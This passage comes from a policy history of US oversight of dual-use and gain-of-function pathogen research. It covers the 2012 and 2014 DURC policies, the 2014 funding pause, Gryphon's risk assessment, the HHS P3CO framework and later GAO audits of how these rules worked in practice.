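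| Listed agent and listed effect, and DURC | Notify the agency within 30 days, submit a draft risk mitigation plan within 90 days, and hold off on the work until the agency approves the plan. |

Institutions had to report in-scope projects even when they decided the work was not DURC, so an agency could see those decisions and object to any it disagreed with.

### Risks, benefits and safeguards

Under the 2012 policy, an agency that identified DURC had to assess the project's risks and benefits, including whether the methods themselves or open access to the results would create a risk. Under NIH's guide, reviewers consider benefits after deciding whether a project is DURC, so a study that might lead to a much better vaccine can still be DURC. Its value then affects how much risk the reviewers will accept.

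NIH doubted that anyone could literally weigh risks against benefits, because that would require putting numbers on both and comparing them on one scale, which it considered rarely if ever possible. It recommended discussion among people of varied backgrounds, who could challenge one another's assumptions, and it accepted qualitative conclusions such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty". It also warned that committee members might be more used to judging the benefits of research than its risks.

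The agency then worked with the institution or researcher on a risk mitigation plan. They could change the experiment's design, tighten safety or security, or test whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against the new strain. They could also arrange regular checks for further DURC and agree in advance how, when and how widely to communicate the results. If these measures could not adequately reduce the risk, the agency had to decide whether to ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research, or refuse or end its funding. NIH expected most DURC to go ahead and most of its findings to reach the public.

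Agencies had more control over proposals than over work already under way. They could write safeguards into a new grant. For an existing grant, they could consider changing the terms, but if that was impossible or undesirable, they were to ask the institution to cooperate voluntarily.

Redaction was also voluntary, as it had been with the bird flu papers. At its March 2012 meeting, the NSABB noted that the United States still lacked a workable way to share sensitive results only with those who needed them, partly because of unresolved legal questions. The 2012 policy did not create one, so a journal that removed details from a paper would also be keeping them from health officials abroad.

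The 2012 policy required each agency to send the president's homeland security adviser two totals within 60 days, by May 28: the number of its projects that involved any listed agent, and the number of those that also matched a listed effect. Within 90 days, by June 27, each agency had to report how many projects were DURC, what the risks were, and which safeguards it had applied or proposed. After that, agencies had to update the figures twice a year.

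Agencies also had to count DURC found in initial proposals separately from DURC found in progress reports. Over time, these figures could have shown how often reviewers failed to foresee a dangerous result. The first set was less informative about this because nobody had screened the older proposals under this policy.

NIH did not set out how it would apply the policy to its grants until August 2013. Under NIH's *Policy on Mitigating Risks of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), staff checked all current and future awards. If a project might be DURC, they added a condition to the grant requiring a letter from the institution's biosafety committee or a similar body. If the institution said the project was not DURC, NIH did its own analysis and made the final decision. It had no similar check when the institution said a project was DURC, presumably because a mistake in that direction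 would only add some paperwork and caution. For DURC projects, NIH also asked to see manuscripts at least 10 business days before the researchers submitted them to a journal.

### What the 2014 policy added

The government released the institutional policy on September 24, 2014, and gave institutions a year to prepare. Federal agencies kept their duties under the 2012 policy, but the new policy assigned the first review to the institutions conducting the research, because officials reasoned that they knew their own laboratories best.

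The principal investigator, who leads a project and is responsible for its scientific direction, had to start the process by notifying the institution's review committee as soon as the work involved a listed agent. The notification had to include the investigator's own assessment of whether any of the seven effects applied. Investigators had to notify the committee again if an effect later appeared or became likely, or if they came to think that work already in scope might be DURC. NIH's guide calls these conditions "triggers" for review. Investigators also had to follow any approved plan, make sure their laboratory staff were trained on DURC, and communicate the results responsibly.

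The committee, which the policy calls an institutional review entity, needed at least five members. Together they had to understand the relevant science, federal policy, and how to assess biosafety and biosecurity risks. Members involved in a project, or with a direct financial interest in it, had to step aside except to answer questions. An institution could set up a new committee, use its existing biosafety committee, or rely on an outside one, including a commercial service. Investigators could appeal a finding of DURC through an internal procedure.

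Each institution also named a contact person for dual-use research, who dealt with the funding agency and answered questions about compliance or found someone who could.

Once an agency received a draft plan, it had 30 days to give an initial response and 60 days to finalize the plan. The institution had 90 days to draft it, so a DURC project could wait five months for permission to start if both used all their time. Committees then had to review each plan at least once a year, and institutions had to report any change in a project's status within 30 days.

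The policy covered all work with the 15 agents at any US institution that received any federal money for life-science research, whoever paid for the work. For a project without federal funding, the institution notified NIH, which passed the case to a suitable agency. Foreign institutions were covered only if they received US funds for research with a listed agent. American companies that took no federal money for life-science research had no obligations, though officials urged them to set up their own reviews.

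An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project involved and for its other life-science research. A violation in one small study, even a privately funded one, could therefore put a great deal of a university's money at risk. An institution that discovered a violation had 30 days to report it and describe how it would prevent another.

### Comments on the draft

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a draft in February 2013 and asked 16 questions about it. The office received 38 responses from 27 entities. Twenty came from research institutions (mostly universities and hospitals), seven from professional associations and a citizens' group, and 11 from private citizens.

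Some of the comments changed the investigator's role in the procedure. Under the draft, investigators reported only that they were using a listed agent, and the committee decided whether any of the effects applied. Nine of the 14 comments on this point favored having investigators assess the effects as well. Two institutions with their own review systems said that involving investigators this way improved compliance and everyone's understanding of DURC. Four comments were against it, on the grounds that the judgment was subjective and investigators lacked the expertise. The final policy requires investigators to assess the effects, but the committee still decides whether any apply.

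The draft also referred to reviewing proposals before institutions submitted them to a funding agency. Eight commenters objected that much of that effort would be wasted because agencies reject many proposals. Officials removed the references. An institution now had to finish its review before the research began, which could be after it won the grant.

Commenters disagreed about whether biosafety committees should review research for dual-use risks, as the Fink committee had proposed a decade earlier. Twelve of 19 thought this would be less burdensome than creating a new body. Four opposed it or wanted more information, and some worried that committee members might not know how to recognize a dual-use risk, or that different institutions would judge similar work differently. Officials left the choice to each institution.

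The Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked whether to extend the policy to all select agents, all microbes or all of the life sciences. Of the 18 comments on expansion, 11 favored the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favored a wider one. Eight warned that expansion would harm research. But one institution that already reviewed all of its recombinant DNA and BSL-3 work for dual-use risks reported no additional burden from doing so.

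Some comments were more specific. Five supported considering weakened strains if there was enough justification. Three supported including genes known to make microbes more dangerous, and two of those comments supported including such genes from any source, not only from listed agents.

Two commenters supported including in silico research, two others asked for guidance on how to review it if it were ever included, and three opposed any change to the scope. The policy's definition of the life sciences includes bioinformatics and modeling, so officials regarded such work as biology, but they left it out of the review. A researcher who used a computer to predict which changes would make a listed virus more transmissible therefore had nothing to report until someone worked with the virus.

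One comment proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing all research that matched any of the seven categories. Like the Maryland group's chart, this would have covered unlisted and new pathogens. But every microbiologist would have had to check their work against seven loosely worded categories, and even a project to make a harmless yeast more stable might have matched the fourth. A committee would soon have dismissed such a project under the definition of DURC, but only after someone had referred it.

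Officials kept the list and the exclusions because many institutions had never reviewed research for DURC, and they wanted the policy to begin with a small, well-defined set of projects. This was an argument about workload, and officials reminded institutions that research outside the scope might also be DURC and left them free to review it under their own rules. They promised to reconsider the scope once institutions had some experience, but the list of agents remained until the policy of July 2026.

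### A bird flu project from proposal to publication

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of whether a highly pathogenic H5N1 strain could become able to spread through the air between mammals. This example leaves aside the separate funding pause on such work that the government announced in October 2014.

When the university applies for funding, it certifies that it complies with the 2014 policy. NIH must complete its own risk assessment before it decides whether to fund the project. If NIH identified the project as DURC at that stage and agreed on a plan, the university would not have to repeat the initial review. This example assumes instead that the university's committee makes the first decision.

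The lead researcher notifies the committee that the project uses a highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, which is on the list. The committee confirms this and checks that the virus is not one of the officially recognized weakened strains. If the team had planned only to model the virus on a computer, the review would stop here.

The researcher's notice also covers the listed effects. The team aims to increase transmissibility, so the fourth category applies even if the experiment is unlikely to succeed. The researcher may add that the virus could adapt to new hosts, which would match the fifth category, although one match is enough. If the team had proposed only to record which strains were circulating in wild birds, the committee would probably have found no listed effect and ended the review.

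The project is now in scope, and the committee has to decide whether it is DURC. The study could reveal how to make a virus with a high death rate spread between mammals, and few people would have any immunity to it. But repeating the work would take a lot of skill, and vaccines or antiviral drugs might limit an outbreak. Given the possible scale of the harm, the committee would very likely decide that the project is DURC. If it decided otherwise, perhaps because the study would only confirm published results, the university would still have to report the match to NIH.

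If the committee completes its review and decides on March 1, the university must notify NIH by March 31. The notice must name the researcher, the virus and the effect, and explain the committee's reasoning.

Next the committee considers the benefits. The results might help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Members might also raise the NSABB minority's objections that the virus could evolve differently in nature and that surveillance systems might be too slow to use the findings.

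The committee, the researcher and NIH then work out a plan. They might ask whether the team could answer its question with a less dangerous strain. The NSABB's dissenters were less worried by Kawaoka's paper partly because his group had used less virulent strains. The plan might also require stronger containment, tests of existing drugs against any new virus, and a halt for further review if the virus begins to spread between animals. It would set out who reads the manuscript before it goes to a journal. The university has until May 30 to submit its draft. If it submits that day, NIH must give an initial response by June 29 and should settle the plan by July 29. The team should not begin until the plan is settled.

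During the study, the committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly becomes resistant to a drug, the project falls into another category, and the researcher must tell the committee at once. The committee can then revise the plan, but NIH has to approve the changes.

When the team is ready to publish, it follows the plan, which might call for delaying publication or leaving out some details. If NIH concludes that no such measure would be adequate, it can ask for further redactions, consider classifying the work, or end the funding. Officials faced much the same choices in 2011, but under the policies NIH and the university would have known about the project before it started.

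If a private foundation paid for the study, the university would have to go through the same process, and NIH would refer the case to an appropriate agency. If the team worked for a company that received no federal money for life-science research, neither policy would require a review.

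## 2013 to 2017: The funding pause and the P3CO framework

Officials wrote the DURC policies to prevent deliberate misuse, but the H5N1 experiments had also raised fears of an accident. A laboratory worker who caught a deadly airborne flu virus could start a pandemic even if nobody misused the published method. Over the next few years, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the debate came to focus on biosafety and on whether the government should fund such research at all.

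The DURC rules were a poor fit for that debate. Their agent list left out the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, as well as every influenza virus except highly pathogenic avian strains and the reconstructed 1918 virus. Officials built a second system for research that might create a pandemic pathogen, which at first covered only H5N1.

### The 2013 criteria for H5N1 research

In November 2012 health officials presented NIH's *A Path Forward*, a proposal for deciding which H5N1 gain-of-function studies HHS should fund. Flu researchers didn't end their voluntary pause until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

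Under the proposal, a study had to meet seven criteria to receive funding. It had to address a question of high significance to public health that no safer, feasible method could answer. The risks of accidents and of theft or misuse had to be manageable, and the type of funding had to let officials oversee the work and add safeguards. Officials also had to expect that the researchers could share the results widely. If the study was likely to make the virus more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect more hosts, it needed evidence that such a virus could evolve naturally in the foreseeable future.

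Officials thought the risks might be worth taking to understand a strain that was likely to emerge naturally, but not to create one that probably never would. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Applicants had to partly answer whether H5N1 could evolve to spread efficiently among people before they could get funding, even though this was one of the main questions the experiments were meant to answer.

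The criterion on sharing results differed from the 2012 DURC policy, which allowed redaction. HHS would generally fund only work it expected could be published in full, and it might refer other proposals to an agency that funded classified research. Officials acknowledged that no one would foresee some of the results.

The proposal also listed findings that would send a study to the department for further review. Several, including resistance to treatment and evasion of detection, came almost word for word from the DURC categories. Government Executive (2013) reported that many participants at an international conference in December thought the framework would cover too much research, including work useful for biodefense. Kawaoka, who had led one of the two H5N1 studies, suggested limiting the framework to research that aimed to make the virus more transmissible through the air.

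The final framework, published on February 21, 2013, was close to what he wanted. It applied to research that officials expected to produce avian flu viruses able to spread between mammals by respiratory droplets, according to Medical Xpress's *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013). HHS later added H7N9, another bird flu virus, but the framework still covered only a small part of the research that could produce a pandemic virus.

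### The October 2014 pause

In 2014 several accidents at federal laboratories made people doubt that even well-equipped institutions could contain dangerous organisms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally exposed its workers to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. In an article reposted by Infowarrior as *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, the *New York Times* recounted that NIH had found vials of smallpox forgotten in a freezer for 50 years. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they suggested that a more dangerous virus might also escape through a simple mistake.

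On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. The DURC definition uses nearly the same phrase.

Scientists could keep testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them. An agency head could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government said it had chosen these viruses because they could cause serious disease and spread easily by the respiratory route. The pause applied to all influenza viruses, not only the highly pathogenic ones. It did not apply to computer modeling or to work with isolated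 genes that produced no infectious virus.

The government stopped ongoing research that it funded through contracts, but it could only ask grant holders to pause theirs voluntarily. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the Congressional Research Service counts 18 letters to 14 institutions. Collins, the NIH director, later said the pause had effectively halted 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten of them, which studied influenza or MERS. He thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the end of 2017, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

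Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The article also reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. Some projects the pause did not cover probably stopped too. At the NSABB's meeting in May 2016, Ryan Ritterson of the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific said many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might cover it. He wanted the government to name people who could tell investigators when their work was not a concern.

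The government had hoped to adopt a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three.

### Gryphon's assessment of risks and benefits

Much of that time went into an assessment that NIH commissioned from Gryphon, which later worked with AI developers. The NSABB advised on the design. Gryphon had to assess how much the risk changed when scientists worked with an enhanced virus instead of a natural one, and what they could learn from the enhanced virus that they could not learn from other research. The study took eight months and ran to more than 1,000 pages. Its leader presented the results in January 2016 (Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*).

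Gryphon analyzed accidents, deliberate acts and benefits separately. For accidents, it multiplied the probability of an infection outside containment by the probability that the resulting outbreak would escape local control, and by the consequences of a global outbreak. Where published data were missing, it interviewed laboratory staff about, for example, how often they infected ferrets and how much virus they handled. It then ran the calculation many times with different plausible values.

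The first factor depended heavily on the laboratory. With the chance of a laboratory infection with seasonal flu at BSL-2 set at 1, the chance at BSL-3 was about 0.10 for a pandemic flu strain, 0.03 for SARS and 0.01 for MERS. For avian flu it was 0.43, but this mostly meant infections of wild birds. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

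Gryphon thought the most dangerous likely result was a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits would carry less total risk than the 1918 virus.

The effect of a given change depended on the starting virus:

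| Starting virus | Changes that raised the risk from accidents |
| --- | --- |
| Seasonal flu | Greater transmissibility, greater virulence or the ability to evade existing immunity. Drug resistance mattered only in rich countries with large drug stockpiles. |
| Past pandemic flu strains | Drug resistance, again only in rich countries. |
| Avian flu | Greater transmissibility between people. |
| SARS and MERS | Greater transmissibility. SARS needed a modest increase to pose a significant pandemic risk, and MERS a large one. |

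These results support the decision to focus on transmissibility in H5N1. They give less support to a rule that treats all gains in dangerous traits as equally serious, because the same change could matter a lot in one virus and very little in another.

Theft and sabotage were harder to model, but Gryphon concluded that biosecurity deserved as much attention as biosafety. A laboratory worker who falls ill after an accident may already be under medical surveillance, while a thief could infect members of the public without anyone noticing. One such attack every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents.

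Gryphon found little remaining danger from publishing new influenza methods, because scientists had already published ways to produce most of the worrying traits. The danger was still significant for coronaviruses, but researchers had no suitable animal model for studying how those viruses spread.

Casagrande said some gain-of-function work had no good substitute. Manufacturers needed flu viruses that grew well in order to make enough vaccine, and drug developers had to study how viruses became resistant. Experiments that increased transmissibility could help officials judge which animal flu viruses threatened people, although other data contributed more. These experiments were most useful when a virus had just emerged.

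The main limitation of Gryphon's assessment was that nobody could use an experiment in ferrets to predict how fast a virus would spread in a city. Gryphon did not know whether the airborne viruses scientists had already made could spread well enough to endanger people. The assessment also studied traits one at a time, although a virus that evades immunity will usually spread better too. Its reassuring results for coronaviruses applied only to SARS and MERS, not to a related virus that nobody had identified.

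Outside experts had little time to check the work. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment before the NSABB's January meeting. He covered only the chapter on accidents.

### The NSABB's 2016 recommendations

The NSABB based its recommendations on the assessment and an ethical analysis by Selgelid (2016). Members unanimously approved them with minor edits on May 24, 2016, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that existing policies did not cover all of that share.

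The board called that part "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning research that could reasonably be expected to generate a pathogen with two attributes. The pathogen had to be both likely to spread easily, widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. The board considered only human pandemics, though it thought a similar process might suit agricultural diseases.

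It recommended that a federal panel with varied expertise review such projects before an agency decided whether to fund them. Members thought some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks. They considered naming studies to ban but preferred general principles that reviewers could apply to any proposal.

The board also wanted oversight to cover privately funded research, including work by US companies abroad. It asked the government to consider collecting data on laboratory accidents and on how institutional committees reached their decisions, partly so that committees would judge similar experiments consistently. It also recommended a public advisory body to examine how well the policies worked. The NSABB could no longer review specific experiments. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) says officials removed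 that task from its charter in April 2012, after the H5N1 controversy.

Gryphon's staff raised problems with the draft definition at the May meeting. Casagrande thought it did not fit well with his findings on viruses that evade immunity. His colleague Corey Meyer worried that it might cover harmless changes to dangerous viruses. Adding a gene for green fluorescent protein to the SARS virus, for example, would leave it as dangerous as before, but the work might still count as research of concern because the resulting virus would be transmissible and virulent.

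### What the P3CO framework covers

On January 9, 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned most of this advice into guidance for federal agencies, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The guidance was not binding and came with no additional money, but an agency could end its part of the pause by adopting a suitable review process. Only HHS did so. It published its framework that December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19.

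P3CO stands for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that has both of the NSABB's attributes. The definition excludes viruses that spread easily but cause only mild colds, as well as deadly viruses that rarely pass between people.

The framework applies only to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning those that result from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The starting pathogen does not have to be a pandemic threat. Natural H5N1 spreads poorly between people, but a version that researchers had made highly transmissible could qualify. Meyer's fluorescent SARS virus would presumably be exempt, because the new gene enhances neither trait.

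Pathogens that circulate in nature, or that scientists have recovered from it, do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. HHS also excluded pathogens modified during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, or during vaccine development and production, such as making faster-growing strains.

The vaccine exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, while the rest of the definition depends on the properties of the organism. Gryphon's results show why officials might want the exclusion and why it carries some risk. High-growth strains were essential to vaccine production, but growth beyond natural levels was the only trait that significantly increased the chance of a dangerous laboratory infection. Casagrande doubted that researchers had much need for such extreme growth.

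### How a project reaches the panel

An investigator applies to an HHS agency, usually NIH, and independent experts judge the proposal's scientific merit. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, staff decide whether the work is reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they must refer the proposal to the department. The words "transfer" and "use" extend this requirement to projects that would study a dangerous virus made by somebody else.

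The department then convenes a panel with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. The panel considers the risks, benefits and proposed safeguards, and applies eight criteria:

1. independent experts have found the research scientifically sound;
2. the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
3. the potential benefits to society justify the risks;
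4. no safer method would answer the question equally well;
5. the investigator and institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents or security breaches;
6. the researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly;
7. the type of funding allows continuing oversight;
8. the research is ethically justifiable.

The panel recommends against funding a project that fails any of these. Otherwise, it may recommend the project as it stands or with changes to the experiments or safeguards. The agency makes the final decision and reports it to HHS and OSTP.

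Two of the criteria had loosened since 2012. The H5N1 proposal required evidence that a virus could evolve naturally in the foreseeable future, and the NSABB wanted scientific evidence that it could arise by natural processes. HHS required only a reasonable judgment that the pathogen was a credible source of a pandemic. The earlier versions also included broad sharing of results, while HHS asked for responsible communication, which leaves room to withhold details.

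### How the trigger differs from the DURC one

| | DURC policies | P3CO framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 15 listed agents and toxins. | No list. Any pathogen may qualify. |
| What brings a project into review | One of seven effects, even a small one. | An expected pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, as a result of enhancement. |
| Main concern | Deliberate misuse. | Accidents as well as misuse. |
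| Who identifies the project | The investigator and the institution's committee, with separate screening by the agency. | The funding agency. |
| Who reviews it | The institution and the agency. | A department-level panel, which advises the agency. |
| Timing | Before the work begins, and again if a new effect appears. | Before the agency decides on funding. |
| Privately funded work | Covered at institutions that receive federal money for life-science research. | Not covered. |

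An experiment to help H5N1 spread between mammals would probably meet both the DURC and P3CO triggers. If the virus were MERS instead, only P3CO could apply, because MERS is not on the DURC list. If a team made the plague bacterium resistant to an antibiotic without making it more transmissible or virulent, the project would match a DURC category but not the P3CO definition. Work that made foot-and-mouth disease more harmful to cattle would also fall under DURC alone.

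P3CO could therefore cover new and unlisted pathogens, which several critics of agent lists had wanted since the Fink report. But it also required a harder prediction, because deciding whether a virus that nobody has made will be "highly" transmissible in people takes expert judgment, and HHS gave no numerical threshold. Unlike the DURC policies, the framework made the seriousness of the danger part of the trigger, as many AI capability thresholds later did.

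Both sets of biological rules remained in force, and OSTP acknowledged that it had adapted many of the safeguards it suggested for P3CO from the 2012 DURC policy. HHS also told its panel to take "extra care" with research expected to produce any of the seven DURC effects, and repeated the list of effects almost word for word. These effects did not trigger a review, but the panel considered them once the funding agency had referred a project.

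### Objections from both sides

People who thought the framework too narrow could point to how many conditions a project had to meet. A pathogen had to be likely to have both attributes, and the agency had to anticipate this. The framework contains no separate referral procedure for a funded project that unexpectedly produces such a pathogen, though the agency could set conditions for monitoring the work. The HHS panel did not review research funded by companies, foundations or other federal departments.

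The funding agency's role in referring projects was another weakness. OSTP had encouraged departments to place the review in an office that did not report to the head of the funding agency, to reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest. The HHS panel did sit above NIH, but it reviewed only the projects that NIH or another HHS agency referred. An agency that wanted to fund a project could avoid the panel by interpreting the definition narrowly, even in good faith.

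OSTP had also asked agencies to be as open as possible with the public about the projects they funded. But the HHS framework does not require the department to publish the panel's membership or reasoning, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether reviewers were too strict or too lenient. NSABB members later criticized the system as vague and secretive, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for more disclosure.

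Others opposed the experiments themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that an accident could harm people around the world, and that safer research might provide the same protection, such as work on vaccines against many strains at once or on faster vaccine manufacturing.

Many virologists feared that the pause would stop useful research. Viruses mutate constantly, and supporters of gain-of-function research argued that studying dangerous changes in advance could help them prepare vaccines and drugs. In NPR's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017), biologists gave this reason for altering viruses such as H7N9, which had killed 40 percent of the more than 1,500 people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some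 scientists were relieved the pause was over and planned to resume their experiments.

Gryphon's assessment partly supports both sides, because Gryphon found a weaker case for making animal flu viruses more transmissible than for work on vaccine strains or drug resistance. A narrow trigger could exempt most of the useful work and still cover the transmissibility experiments, as long as agencies recognized those experiments and sent them to the panel.

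## 2012 to 2023: What the biological triggers caught and what they missed

Between 2018 and 2024, US health officials sent only four projects to the P3CO panel, which reviewed research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The panel accepted two with changes and rejected the most dangerous parts of the other two. The DURC policies applied to far more research, but agencies report the results of those reviews to the White House and do not publish them. Neither set of figures shows how many dangerous projects reviewers missed. Evidence about missed projects comes mainly from three official reviews published in 2023 and from individual cases.

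### Projects under the DURC policies

*High Risk Research* (2026) is a report on how health agencies reviewed pathogen research, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. According to the report, NIH officials estimated that they supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents and toxins between December 2017 and June 2024. These annual figures can't be added together, because many projects run for several years. They also leave out other departments and the first five years of the policy.

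Many of these projects may have had none of the seven effects. The 2012 policy requires agencies to report twice a year how many projects matched an effect and how many they judged to be DURC, but agencies do not publish either total. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that nothing required them to. CDC and ASPR officials supported releasing general figures, though CDC officials wanted any disclosure to take account of security risks and proprietary information. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year, so agencies could probably release DURC totals without revealing sensitive information.

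HHS agencies supported some DURC projects, and in December 2024 they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on the projects' risks and safeguards. ASPR and FDA said they had funded no DURC projects by then. ASPR's guidance rules out funding gain-of-function research, so its total would have been low no matter how well its reviewers applied the DURC policies.

Agencies seem to have made little use of voluntary redaction, the most disputed safeguard. In June 2017 a White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported using it in a plan for a DURC project. This fits NIH's expectation that most DURC findings would reach the public. The official's statement doesn't show how often agencies used less visible safeguards, such as changing an experiment before it began.

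### The four P3CO reviews

More is public about the P3CO panel's decisions. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists all four projects and their outcomes. Two were studies of how bird flu viruses might spread through the air or between mammals. NIH had funded both after peer review in 2013 and redirected the money to other work during the 2014 pause. NIH sent both studies to the panel in 2018. The panel found that no safer method would answer the researchers' questions as well, and it recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. NIH released the money in 2019.

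That year NIH also referred a project from a network of influenza research centers. According to ASPR, the panel found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and NIH funded only the rest. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports instead that the panel found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. In both accounts, NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work. The panel also rejected the enhanced-pathogen part of a project referred in 2024, and NIH funded none of that project.

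The panel was therefore willing to object when a project reached it. But officials had already identified the two bird flu studies during the funding pause. Agencies found at most two more projects under the framework in about six years.

### What the low numbers could mean

Four may be about right. The NSABB had expected only a small share of gain-of-function research to need extra oversight, and the Maryland group's earlier survey suggested that even the group's much broader system would have covered the work in very few papers.

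The rules may also have deterred dangerous work. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on potential pandemic pathogens, has an internal committee that decides which proposals need departmental review. According to GAO, a researcher whose proposal needs review can go to the panel, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. The panel's figures omit anyone who removes a dangerous experiment at this point, even though the rule has worked as intended. They would also omit a researcher who gave up a useful and fairly safe experiment to avoid the delay.

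Or agencies may have failed to recognize projects that met the definition. U.S. Right to Know reported that Mary Denigan-Macauley, who led GAO's work on the subject, pointed to the three referrals made by then and said that without a consistent definition, no one could be sure the panel saw every relevant project. She did not identify a project that NIH should have referred.

To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many proposals NIAID staff flagged and how many of those the researchers then changed or withdrew. Someone independent would also have to check a sample of the proposals that nobody flagged. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended a similar check to the White House in *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), with NIH examining a subset of institutions' reviews. GAO's 2026 audit could not provide this information because the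 auditors studied agencies' procedures without testing whether staff followed them.

Even a thorough check would find many more "missed" projects under GAO's definition than under the P3CO framework's, which was narrower. GAO counted any new or altered trait that could increase illness or death in people. It included a 2015 study of a hybrid SARS-like virus that could infect human airway cells, and experiments on a vaccine designed to spread among wild animals and protect them from Ebola, even though these experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people.

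A decade without a confirmed disaster is weak evidence that the rules worked, because such disasters are presumably rare even when oversight is poor. None of the 11 articles and seven policy reports that GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

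### Different judgments about the same work

GAO's main criticism in 2023 concerned the words "reasonably anticipated". HHS had never explained how likely a project had to be to produce an enhanced pathogen before a funding agency referred it. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others certain. The framework cited examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these only repeated the definition.

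Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. HHS and CDC staff conceded that the phrase was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were well defined. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a project, in which it told staff to err on the side of inclusion. This gives some reassurance that staff were not deliberately under-referring projects, but the guidance does not specify how high a probability warrants referral.

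GAO also could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because HHS did not disclose the members' qualifications. The panel's chair said confidentiality protected members' privacy and safety, and officials reported threats against staff whom people associated with gain-of-function research. GAO thought HHS could describe the members' expertise and explain how they applied the criteria without naming anyone. By December 2025, HHS had not adopted these recommendations.

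In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Patterson (2012), then NIH's associate director for science policy, told the agency's advisers that identifying DURC was more of a judgment call than reviewing research on animals, human subjects or recombinant DNA. She added that scientists' usual training did not teach them to assess how someone might misuse their work.

Thomann (2012), in *Duke University Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*, described three projects that the committee reviewed in 2006 and 2007, before there was a federal policy. On its form, the university asked researchers to consider the NSABB's seven categories and any other way someone could misuse their work.

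| Project | Concern | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing genes that might make a urinary tract bacterium more virulent | A more harmful strain | The researcher took training and added a plan for recognizing and handling such a strain. |
| Using part of the tetanus toxin to block signals from nerve cells in animals | A toxin that was easier to spread | The researcher replaced the toxin component with a harmless marker. |
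| Adapting dengue virus to grow in fruit fly cells | A change in the virus's host range | Duke found no meaningful potential for misuse, and the work went ahead unchanged. |

In the dengue case, a NIAID program officer raised the concern after NIH had approved the grant, but asked only for a review. Duke's committee disagreed with the concern because the technique was old, the virus would probably become weaker, and fruit flies do not carry dengue. NIH went on to award the money.

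In the other two cases, the researchers' forms covered laboratory safety but not misuse. Thomann concluded that investigators were not fully ready to identify dual-use research themselves, though training could help. He thought the time required was modest and the benefit of review "plausible but unproven". Duke presumably chose these three cases from its own reviews because they were instructive, so they don't show how common such cases are. But none of the organisms or toxins involved was on the list that officials adopted in 2012, so the federal policies would not have required any of the three reviews.

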